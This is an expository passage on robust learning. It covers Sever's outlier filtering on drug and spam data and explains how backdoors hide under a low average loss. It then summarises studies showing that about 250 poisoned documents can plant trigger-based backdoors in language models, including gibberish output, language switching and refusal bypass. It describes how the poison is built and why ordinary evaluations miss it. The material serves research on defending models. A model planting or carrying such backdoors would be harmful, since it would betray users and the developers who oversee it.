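When the parameters are unbounded, false gradients are dangerous because the standard algorithms can move exponentially fast. In a 400-round simulation with the loss |w − 1|, reversing 20 gradients sent a standard learner far from the correct answer. Zhang and Cutkosky shorten any gradient longer than G and add a penalty that discourages large parameters. If G is unknown, their bound has an extra term, (‖u‖² + G²)·k.

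Dividing the corruption part of the regret by T gives ‖u‖G·k/T, which is proportional to the corrupted fraction ε = k/T rather than to its square root. This improvement comes from a stronger assumption, since G bounds every true gradient and σ bounds only their variance. In d dimensions, G may be √d times larger than σ, in which case the bound is smaller than σ√ε only if ε is below 1/d.

### Tests on drug and spam data

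The experiments with Sever, published in 2019, used linear models and planted outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random filter with a simpler rule that deletes a fixed share of the points, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds. They compared it with six baselines. One deletes nothing, and four delete points that have unusual features, a large loss, a large gradient, or a gradient far from the average. The sixth, RANSAC, fits many random subsamples and keeps the best fit. They chose RANSAC's fit by test error, an advantage it would not have in practice.

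The regression task was predicting the activity of drug molecules, using 3,084 training points with 410 features. The attackers wanted the learner to output w = 0, which predicts the same response for every molecule. They put all the planted points near a single location and gave them a common response, chosen so that at w = 0 their total gradient cancels that of the real data. They then tuned the location and response to make the baselines fail.

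For classification, they trained a support vector machine to recognise spam, using 4,137 training emails from Enron with 5,116 features. The planted emails came from an existing attack algorithm run with 96 different settings.

| Task | Planted share | Error on clean data | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |

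The spam figure is Sever's worst result over all the attacks. The paper rounds it to 7.4 per cent in its abstract and 7.3 per cent in its introduction. One per cent of bad data still more than doubled Sever's error, but it harmed the baselines much more.

On the drug data, Sever's lead over the best baseline was small. Most baselines did worse than deleting nothing, because they gave the planted points ordinary scores and deleted mainly good data, which increased the influence of the bad points. Sever gave the same planted points scores far above the rest. When few points were planted, every method beat the error on the original data, apparently because the data contained a few natural outliers that they all removed.

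When 3 per cent of the spam data was bad, Sever's error stayed at or below 7 per cent in 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher in the other six, reaching 13.53 per cent. In those six, the first fit classified some planted emails correctly. The hinge loss has a zero gradient on points classified correctly by a wide enough margin, so these emails had low outlier scores. After the filter deleted other planted emails, the new fit misclassified the remaining ones, and the filter could then detect them. The experiments had stopped after two rounds of filtering, and adding a third reduced all six errors to 7.4 per cent or less.

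The setting favoured the learner in some respects. The number of points to delete depended on ε, which a real learner would have to guess, and the learner tuned its models' regularisation on clean data. The theory does not explain the results, because for regression with d = 410 features and ε = 0.1, Sever's theorem requires about d⁵/ε² points, or 10¹⁵, and the experiment had about 3,000. The results are evidence that the filter can work well even when the conditions of its proof do not hold, at least against the attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues tried.

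### Why a low average loss can hide a backdoor

Sever's theorem also covers non-convex losses, and Diakonikolas and colleagues present the method as suitable for neural networks, though their experiments test it only on ridge regression and support vector machines. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a neural network, because a critical point of f̄ may be far from its minimum. Even a learner that reached the minimum could do badly on inputs that p* rarely produces, because f̄ is an average over p* and losses on those inputs barely affect it.

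An adversary can exploit this with a backdoor, by planting training examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, and to behave normally otherwise. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and raises the loss there by 10, f̄ rises by only 0.00001. If p* never produces the trigger, f̄ doesn't change.

A linear spam filter can have a backdoor too. If a made-up word never occurs in genuine training email, its weight in the classifier has no effect on f̄. An adversary can plant spam that contains the word and is labeled "not spam", until the word alone is enough to get a message through. Once the classifier has learned this well enough, the planted emails have zero hinge-loss gradients, and Sever scores them near zero. In the experiments, hidden outliers reappeared after others were removed, but these emails may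 stay hidden. Sever's theorem still holds, because the classifier may be excellent on average over p*.

Strong convexity would prevent this by keeping w, including the trigger word's weight, close to w*. But points drawn from p* do not contain the trigger, so its feature is always zero and f̄ has no curvature in that direction. For the same reason, verified data drawn from p* cannot show whether a model has a backdoor.

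The distributionally robust objective gives some protection to linear models. Adding the trigger moves every input by the same distance, so the triggered distribution lies within ρ of p* if ρ is at least that distance. The worst-case loss then includes the loss on triggered inputs. A larger ρ also penalizes w more heavily, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

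Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much data such an attack on a language model needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports their experiment, the largest of its kind up to then, which was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

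The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Taking this share as ε gives √ε ≈ 0.0013, so a corruption term of order Dσ√ε would be tiny. From the smallest model to the largest, ε fell by a factor of about 22, which would shrink this term more than fourfold, but the attack worked equally well. The theory's assumptions do not hold for these models, but the comparison shows that a bound on average loss can tighten without making a backdoor harder to plant.

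So few documents would also be hard to detect with a test based on variance. At this ε, their gradients would have to lie about 790σ from the rest to add σ² to the variance.

Souly and colleagues tested a second kind of backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The models stayed in English without the trigger, even when they saw a similar string, so ordinary evaluations could easily miss the backdoor.

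The evidence from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, is less consistent. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In a similar attack in *BackdoorLLM* (2024), quadrupling the poisoned examples from 100 to 400 raised the success rate only from 82.7 to 87.9 per cent. But *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger models needed more poison. On one dataset, a 3 per cent share was enough for a model with 7 billion parameters, but a model with 13 billion needed at least 5 per cent and one with 30 billion at least 10 per cent. These findings may be compatible, because the 2025 fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues mainly varied the amount of clean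 data, not the size of the model.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In the language-switching test, the success rate declined over at least 1,700 additional steps, and how quickly it fell depended on how the adversary had spread the poison. Developers normally train a language model further after this first stage, so an attack matters only if it survives that training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks its backdoors through three later training stages, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its runs with less than 0.1 per cent poison use one random seed each, so they cannot show how much the outcome varies by chance.

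The 250-document result also concerns a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading systems. The experiment makes attacks through public training data more plausible, but does not show that 250 documents could plant a complex policy for stealing data in one of those systems.
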